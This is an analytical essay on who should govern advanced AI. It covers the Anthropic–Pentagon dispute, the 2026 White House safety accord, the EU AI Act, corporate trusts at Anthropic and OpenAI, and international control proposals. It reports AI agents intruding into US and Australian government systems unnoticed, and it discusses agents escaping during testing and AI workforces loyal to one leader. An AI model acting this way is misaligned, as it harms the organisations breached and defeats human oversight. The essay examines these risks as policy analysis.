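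One can also read it as a company overruling an elected government. If a company that nobody elected decides which lawful operations an army may carry out, it takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can dismiss. Rifle makers have no say in where soldiers aim, but an AI developer can keep a say through its contracts and the way it trains its models. If enemy drones attacked too quickly for a person to approve each response, a defending system trained to wait for approval would bind the commander to the company's choice. Anthropic's limits may be good ones, but another chief executive could use the same power to withhold AI from a government that planned to break up the company.

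The first reading fits the events better, mainly because Anthropic stated its terms openly and the department had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not overrule the department. The government's treatment of Anthropic after the refusal is also hard to explain by military need alone, though the appeals court's majority accepted that the department had a real security concern. The second reading would be much stronger if one company pulled so far ahead that the armed forces had no adequate alternative, as in Cotra's scenario.

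The comparison with soldiers is also weak because soldiers each decide for themselves, whereas a few executives made this decision for every copy of Claude. It would be better for a legislature to decide. Congress could prohibit particular uses of AI in war and surveillance, and that law would bind every supplier and every president until Congress repealed it.

### The commitment of 29 September

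Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed an agreement with the president at the White House. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The agreement's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but most reports call it the accord.

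It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

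Under the accord, each company promises to:

- set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- give a team the job of preventing models from hacking or entering systems they should not;
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- have an independent committee of its board review the findings.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review, and the developer would still have kept its promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. Companies also pay their own financial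 auditors, but since 2002 US law has limited the other services those auditors can sell them, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. AI auditors under the accord face no such limits or inspections.

The accord contains no sanctions. According to Görgen, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for what is in them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that break it but did not specify them.

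On 3 December the companies accepted some deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had examined a model.

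Supporters regard the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text allows that its measures may later become law. With Congress deadlocked over AI legislation, a voluntary agreement was also quicker to reach than a statute. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The intrusions into US government websites support Pascal's view, because a company can't report intrusions it has failed to notice, and it took outsiders to notice these.

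American developers still face some binding rules despite federal inaction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

### The Super Intelligence Force

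On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead federal policy on AI. Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the Force to AI beyond human ability. Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's efforts so that the United States leads in AI, and would protect and improve American lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not say what powers it would have. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, though consultation does not give them a vote.

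These two aims can conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress separated the two jobs after years of complaints that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. Clayton's task force has a similar double role but lacks the commission's legal powers. So far its main visible achievement is the set of deadlines from December.

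Even so, a company might find it hard to refuse. The president influences federal contracts and security designations, and developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. One of the Force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is a senior official at the Department of War. A request from the Force may work much like an order, but a court would find it harder to review than a published regulation because there would be no text to strike down. The Force could therefore have considerable power over companies, and the public would have little way of knowing how it used that power.

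### What the European Commission can do

The European Union took a different approach. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

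The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

| | The September accord | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | An auditor the company hires | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The Commission |
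| Penalty for failure | None | Fines, restriction or recall |
| Who can review the penalty | Not applicable | The EU's Court of Justice |

On paper, the Commission is far stronger than anything the accord created, but a few months is too short a time to judge how well it will use its powers. Those powers also have important gaps. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it could not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's. It also exempts much of the research and testing that developers do before releasing a model, even though agents can escape during testing. The Commission's power over American companies depends on those companies wanting European customers.

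National governments nominate the European Commission's members, and the elected European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds majority. Voters have less direct say over the Commission than over a president, but the Commission has no army with which to stage a coup.

### AI and the limits on presidential power

Powers to inspect companies do not restrain the government's own use of AI. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. Even with broad legal authority, one person cannot direct the work of some two million civilian employees. They interpret instructions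 in their own way, carry them out slowly, and sometimes resign or talk to journalists.

If AI did the work of tax inspectors, a president who wanted to pursue political opponents might need only to have the president's office change the AI's instructions, and the change could apply to every case the same day. AI could also make selective enforcement much easier. Officials lack the time to pursue every minor offence, which protects most people most of the time, but an AI system could search for every offence that a chosen group had ever committed.

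A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the systems must be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These requirements are a sensible precaution against malfunctions, but they do less to prevent a president from misusing a system that works, since one that carried out every presidential instruction would be highly controllable.

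Rozenshtein's argument is about a president's practical power. AI gives a president no new legal authority, courts can still strike down an order, and the states run their own police and elections. Automation could even help investigators, because a written instruction to an AI system may leave a better record than a spoken one to an official. But someone outside the executive branch must be able to obtain and understand that record. Most federal work still depends on people, so for now the argument is mainly a warning about what will happen as AI replaces them.

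### Giving legislatures and courts their own AI

Fisher (2025) argues in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on adapting democracy to AI, that if AI strengthens presidents, it could also strengthen the institutions that check them. Like Forethought, Fisher worries about AI workforces that never refuse an order. Fisher thinks new laws are necessary but not enough, because a legislature without AI could not tell whether an executive branch that used it heavily was obeying them. Fisher would therefore have legislatures and courts use AI to expand their oversight, with people still making the decisions. The aim is a system that would survive even if voters elected a would-be tyrant.

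A congressional committee that receives a million pages of agency records can read only a small part of them before the next election. With strong AI, it could search them all in a day and find where they contradict earlier testimony. A court could check whether an agency's system had treated similar people alike across all the system's decisions, instead of relying on the few that reached a judge. Journalists need these tools too, and their work would be especially valuable if the president's party controlled Congress and did not want to investigate.

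How quickly courts rule also matters. Hegseth made his determination on 3 March, and the appeals court did not rule on whether the exclusion was lawful until 25 September, 206 days later. By then, the 180 days for removing Claude had run out. AI could help courts prepare cases faster, but hearing both sides properly will always take some time. For the most dangerous uses, it may therefore be safer to require a court's approval beforehand.

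The first difficulty is who supplies the AI. A legislature that rented its AI from the company it was investigating, or from a contractor the president could threaten, would be in the same position as the fictional Oversight Council, which depended on Apex. The legislature would need several suppliers and its own staff to test their systems. Congress once had a body of technical experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, but closed it in 1995 to save money.

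Better analysis also cannot replace the power to make agencies and officials comply. AI can read a million pages only if the agency hands them over, and a court that finds an order illegal still needs officials to obey its judgment. Access to AI therefore has to come with legal rights to see documents and the instructions that government systems follow.

Timing may be the greatest obstacle. Fisher also wants the United States to modernise its government and military, for fear of losing to China, and insists that stronger oversight must come at the same time. But a president can order faster adoption with a memorandum, as happened in June, while stronger oversight requires Congress to agree on a budget and a law. Without a rule that ties adoption to oversight, the executive branch will probably get its AI first. Congress could make such a rule by refusing to fund automation in any agency whose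 systems it cannot inspect.

### An elected government under the four tests

Within its own borders, a government is much stronger than any other candidate for keeping humans in charge. It can tax a company, shut its data centres and imprison its executives. The US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic over a contract, then asked for safety promises that nobody can enforce, so its weakness over safety in 2026 was largely a choice. It may lose that choice if it comes to depend on AI companies.

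Voters can remove a president at the next election, and Congress can do so sooner through impeachment, though the Senate has never convicted a president. Four years is a long time given how fast AI is advancing, and the people who lead the Super Intelligence Force answer to voters only through the president. Voters' power to remove a president also depends on honest elections, which a leader with loyal AI might be able to prevent.

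Limits on the government's power also had some effect in 2026. Lin ruled against the president's officials and blocked their campaign against Anthropic. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court's majority did. Secrecy is greatest in that field, and a coup is most likely to begin there. Outside national security, a company or citizen can usually learn the government's reasons and challenge them.

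Even a healthy democracy does badly at representing people outside its borders. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else can vote for the government that oversees most of the leading developers. An American company's agent entered Australians' health portal, but those Australians had no say in the accord that followed. Görgen observes that no governments from the Global South attended the meetings. Anthropic risked its business with the military over a contract term that protected only Americans from mass surveillance.

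An American president has a reason to care about foreigners when their countries are allies or customers, and the EU can protect its residents because companies want access to its market. Countries such as Kenya and Bolivia have much less to bargain with. A US government fully accountable to its own voters could therefore still leave most of the world's people subject to decisions they cannot influence, unless a treaty gave other states some authority over those decisions.

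## Company trusts and foundations that claim to serve humanity

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI developers, claim to work for everybody, including people who have no vote in the United States. Each answers to a separate body that is meant to hold it to that claim. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's.

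Both companies are public benefit corporations. An ordinary company's directors work mainly for its shareholders, but a public benefit corporation's directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any decision about a model could fit those words, so it matters a great deal who decides and who can overrule them.

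### Two shares that control Anthropic

Anthropic joined the stock market in November 2026, when investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Their votes count for little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before the sale, describes two special shares that carry no claim on profits but most of the control:

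- *The trust's share* elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors.
- *The founders' share* belongs to a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

The founders' share has no vote on the trust's four seats. On most other shareholder questions, the founders win if they agree among themselves, even if everyone else votes against them. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The trust's share has no expiry date.

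A majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. One of the five seats is currently vacant, and four people hold the others: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

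In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven. However, Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires an additional approval. Without it, the trust would have chosen only three directors, one short of a majority.

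### Who can overrule the trust

Before the share sale, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to oversee, can now overrule it together. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that vote only on certain matters.

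Overruling the trust would still be difficult, because the chief executive could not do it alone and changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. Outsiders have also found it hard to work out the exact rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), found no provision in the company's pre-sale charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. A voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors was also private.

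### Stopping a release at Anthropic

If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that Anthropic's safety staff considered too dangerous, neither the staff nor the trustees would have a formal vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a question.

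Amodei could therefore go ahead unless the directors intervened. If all seven voted, four votes would be enough to stop him, so the trust's four directors could do it on their own.

In early October, though, the trust had only three directors in office. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not yet appointed a replacement. This left the trust without a majority, because there were three other directors: Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, who was the investors' choice according to loops. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over a release, Amodei could have approved it himself.

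If the trust's directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace them. If the trustees decide this by majority, as they do when they appoint trustees, three people could replace most of Anthropic's board. The new directors could then block the release or dismiss Amodei.

His remaining option would be to ask the founders and employees to overrule the trust. He and Daniela are two of the seven founders, so they would need two more for a majority. The employees might be harder to win over, particularly if the safety staff had already persuaded them that the model was dangerous. Much would depend on how quickly everyone acted, because it is harder to withdraw a model once thousands of companies are using it than to hold it back.

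### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of that business, but its control does not depend on the size of its stake. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object to the change. They attached conditions:

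- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- When directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' returns.
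- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly giving out grants.

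Owning shares in a company is different from controlling it. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares have no ordinary votes, so the fund could pay for a great deal of medical research but could not delay a model.

### Stopping a release at OpenAI

If Sam Altman wanted to release a model over his safety staff's objections, an internal Safety Advisory Group would first assess the risks and recommend safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, would then decide. The foundation's committee could overrule that decision. By default, committees of Delaware corporations act by majority vote, so a handful of people could stop the release without removing anyone from office.

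Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single model. They would have to work through the directors and, if the directors refused, start a fight over who ran the company. OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to the disagreement in this example because a committee can say no and still work with the same chief executive afterward.

The committee's weakness is that its members depend on the rest of the foundation's board, which chooses its own successors. Altman and most of the company's other directors sat on that board when the new structure took effect. The board could try to replace a committee that kept blocking profitable models, though the attorneys general might object.

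The conditions could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. An elected official would then have to decide whether to loosen a safeguard that investors disliked.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's earlier board had already shown that a legal power may have little effect in practice. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board controlled the non-profit, which controlled the company, so it needed nobody's permission, and investors had no vote.

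But the investors and staff could leave. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within four days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis therefore does not show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. Staff might be more evenly divided over a specific danger than they were over the sudden loss of a popular chief executive. The directors also gave employees little explanation, and a board that documented its safety concerns might win more support.

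Even so, the crisis shows that a board can win a vote and still not get its way if the company cannot run without the people who oppose it. The same kind of dependence has restrained rulers, but in 2023 it restrained the board and protected the chief executive it oversaw.

The foundation's right to choose every director would not have prevented this, since the old board already had complete control on paper. OpenAI has added a way to stop a model without dismissing Altman, and outside officials now have an agreement to enforce. Employees and investors would have less reason to revolt over one delayed product than over Altman's dismissal. If they did revolt, the committee would have no more power over them than the old board had.

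A board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive if AI could replace employees who threatened to leave. But the chief executive directs the company's systems every day, while directors meet only occasionally. If the AI workforce obeyed management, the board's orders could go unexecuted.

### Protection from investors

The companies defend these bodies mainly by arguing that they can put safety ahead of profit when shareholders would not. Anthropic says the trust insulates its trustees from financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. The founders' extra votes are also meant to help insulate Amodei and the other founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

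The arrangement does keep large investors from voting on general matters. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both in shares without that vote. A fund that wanted faster releases could sell its stock or complain, but it could not replace the board.

Investors can exert pressure in other ways, especially when they are also suppliers. Contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing from some of its suppliers and what happens if it does not pay its rent, though Zinner finds no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Its net proceeds of roughly $117 billion from selling shares would cover payments at that rate for about 20 months, so it could afford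 to hold back a model for a while. Doing so repeatedly would be much harder, because its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion.

Protecting founders from investor pressure also doesn't limit the founders' own ambitions. A founder who believes that only Anthropic can build advanced AI safely may be as reluctant to stop as an investor who wants a higher share price.

### Acting faster than a government

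A company's overseers can also move faster than a government. Its directors can see confidential test results and meet the same afternoon, while the appeals court took more than six months to rule on the government's exclusion of Claude. If an AI system were about to escape or help someone attack a power grid, a delay of months could matter more than who elected the decision-makers.

This is a good argument for having someone inside the company who can stop a release, but a weaker one for giving that person the final say. A hospital can suspend a surgeon at once and still have to justify the suspension to a regulator later. Speed also depends on people using their powers, and the trust left its fourth board seat empty for more than four months in a year when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

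### The public appoints nobody

No one outside Anthropic and its trust elects the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier says this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Companies have asked members of the public how AI should behave, but those people had no power to dismiss anyone who ignored their views.

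Expertise could justify appointing trustees rather than electing them. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the fields the trustees should know, yet none of the current four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Experienced administrators may be good at noticing when executives are hiding something, but they would still need independent technical advice to judge whether a particular model was safe. The most obvious people to ask would be the company's own safety staff, who are not independent of the company.

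Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the public's interests with profit. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A translator who lost work because of Claude could not bring such a suit unless they owned shares and joined with wealthier shareholders to reach the threshold.

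OpenAI has a slightly stronger connection to the public because voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who can investigate whether its foundation is pursuing its charitable purpose. But AI is one of many issues in those elections, and most of the people OpenAI affects live elsewhere.

### The trust and the foundation under the four tests

Each body can compel only its own company, so Anthropic's trust cannot replace a regulator. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months, a competitor could release a similar one the next day. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

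Accountability is weak at both companies. The directors can lose their jobs, but the people above them mostly choose one another. Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule its trustees, but that doesn't help a member of the public who thinks the trustees have been too lenient with the founders. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI are a better check because they are outside the company, but they only enforce the agreement and don't choose the foundation's directors.

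Anthropic's directors have wider formal duties than an American president because they must consider people materially affected by the company's conduct, wherever they live. In principle, a patient in Kenya counts as much as one in Ohio. But neither patient can make the directors act on that duty, while large customers can at least take their business elsewhere.

The trustees' own power is fairly well limited. They have no armed forces, cannot set the company's strategy and do not command its AI, so it is hard to see how they could seize power on their own. The same weakness makes them a poor defence against a chief executive whose AI workforce is loyal only to him. They could vote to dismiss him, but someone would still have to cut off his access to the systems.

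## International authorities, from atomic energy in 1946 to AI

A trust can restrain only its own company, and a government can restrain only the companies within its reach. If the United States stopped a dangerous project, a developer elsewhere could continue the same work. A treaty could bind many states at once. In September 2026, France's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that countries must now regulate AI as they once had to regulate the atom, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The first plan for regulating the atom, which was never adopted, went much further than anything governments are now discussing for AI.

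### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority take control of the technology. His speech became known as *The Baruch Plan*. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the plan's design followed a US government report from that March, mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

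The authority would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and owned what those plants produced. Governments and companies could have done safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals, with a licence from the authority. Its inspectors would have searched for secret mines and plants.

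The authority's ownership of plants was meant to make inspection easier. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so an inspector who finds a national plant has to work out what its owners intend. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its owners intend. The March report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries. A government that seized those on its territory would then gain no lasting advantage, because its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

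Baruch added a rule that no state could use the veto to protect anyone who broke the atomic agreement, though the veto would remain for other matters. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, so without the rule, a permanent member caught building a bomb could have blocked its own punishment. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the March report, thought the rule added nothing, since punishing a great power would have meant war in any case. He also thought it would probably lead the Soviet Union to refuse its consent.

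Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. According to a telegram from Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, states would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Detailed controls would come later. The plans differed in which country would take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors under Baruch's plan while the United States kept its bombs until the authority was working. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any.

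Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on a majority. The commission's vote on 30 December supports the claim about an American majority. Ten of its twelve members approved a report based on the plan, and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, according to a newspaper story of the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict.

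Historians explain the failure in different ways. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway discusses documents from Stalin's archive that show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely. But according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his scientists tested one four years later. Barton Bernstein blames both governments, because neither would take the risks the other demanded.

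The Soviet documents suggest that dropping the rule on vetoes would not have been enough. They cannot show how Stalin would have answered an offer to give up the American bombs sooner, because nobody made one. An AI treaty would raise the same question of who moves first. The leading country would have to stop while still unsure that its rivals had stopped.

### The inspection agency of 1957

Governments settled for much less when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency has no power to take over a country's mines or plants. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

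North Korea shows how little this can achieve against a determined government. It expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, and the board reported it to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council expressed concern but imposed no penalty that year. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

Still, unlike the authority Baruch proposed, the agency exists. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more have the skills and money to build them. Inspections are part of the reason, along with alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

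An AI agency with similar powers could inspect large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would have less time to raise the alarm. Producing enough material for a bomb usually takes months or years, while a trained AI model is a computer file that a thief with access can copy in hours.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Proposals for AI vary in how centralised they are. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the methods behind modern AI, suggested one of the least centralised. He argues that an international network of laboratories should research safe and defensive AI. The defensive systems would protect people against "rogue" AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them.

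The members would be public-interest laboratories in several countries, under the joint oversight of their governments. Voting rules would matter less here than in a single project, because no one vote could redirect all the work. If an authoritarian leader took over the laboratory in one country, the others could keep developing defences, including against that leader.

The same separation makes secrets harder to keep, since a thief needs to get into only one laboratory. If ten laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The laboratories would therefore need common security standards and a way to exclude a member that ignored them.

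People outside the member countries could benefit too. A tool that finds flaws in hospital software would be as useful in Bolivia as in Canada if the network shared it. But a research network has no power over states that stay outside it, or over companies anywhere, so a company could still build the system that the network was trying to defend against.

Bengio would close part of this gap with other measures. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that frontier AI should require a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He named concentration of power as one of three major threats from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). He also wants a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Someone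 would have to issue and enforce the licences, which would give governments more power than a research network does.

### A single project for the whole world

At the other extreme, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that frontier AI be built only by one international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development, fund a single highly secure facility, and share the benefits fairly among themselves. This is close to Baruch's design, with frontier AI in place of bomb material.

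The hardest choice is how to distribute votes. If every state had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, the 97 least populous members, with less than 5% of the world's people, could outvote the other 96. The United States and China would be unlikely to hand over their best technology on those terms. If the Security Council governed the project instead, any of its five permanent members could block action.

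Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a UN-led project with one run by a group of democracies. The UN version would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race or a war. However, it would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could get stuck in the Security Council.

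A state that refused to join would share in the benefits only if the members allowed it. The members would also have to decide what to do if that state built its own frontier AI. They could cut off its chip supply and other trade, but the last resort would be force, as it would have been against a country with a secret bomb plant in 1946.

### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat began as an international organisation that owned and ran the world's communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, and it reached every continent by 1969. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar present it as a precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the technology to build the system alone and was under little pressure to share it, but it wanted goodwill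 in poorer countries during the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small.

MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether an international AI project is a good idea. MacAskill went further in January 2026. He tentatively favours one and has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", though he expects many of the details to be wrong:

- *Members.* There would be nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other states and very large companies could buy shares later. China could join, and Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make China more willing.
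- *Votes.* The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would follow shares, but companies would not vote.
- *Security.* Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold one encrypted part of the model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.
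- *Benefits.* Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and could buy the most advanced chips.
- *States outside.* A country would be in good standing if it launched no attacks on members and trained no model above 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade.

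This arrangement is still very centralised, because members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave them permission. One or more private companies would do the work under contract. The 10²⁷ threshold matches Aguirre's training limit, but here a state could cross it with the project's approval.

The plan spreads the data centres among several countries, reviving an idea from 1946. The kill switches and the divided model are meant to stop the United States from taking full control once the AI is finished. They would be most useful against a slow or open attempt. An army that seized an American data centre could try to disconnect its kill switch before it was used. Dividing the model protects only the stored copies, because a model has to be unlocked while it is running.

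### What 40% of the votes can do

Suppose an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and one state holds 40%. The other states have 60% between them, which is less than 66.7%, so they can pass nothing without it. But it cannot pass anything alone either. It has to find another 26.7 percentage points, which is about 44% of the votes that the others hold. For a state with share *v* and a threshold *q*:

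it can block a decision if *v* > 1 − *q*

it can pass a decision alone if *v* ≥ *q*

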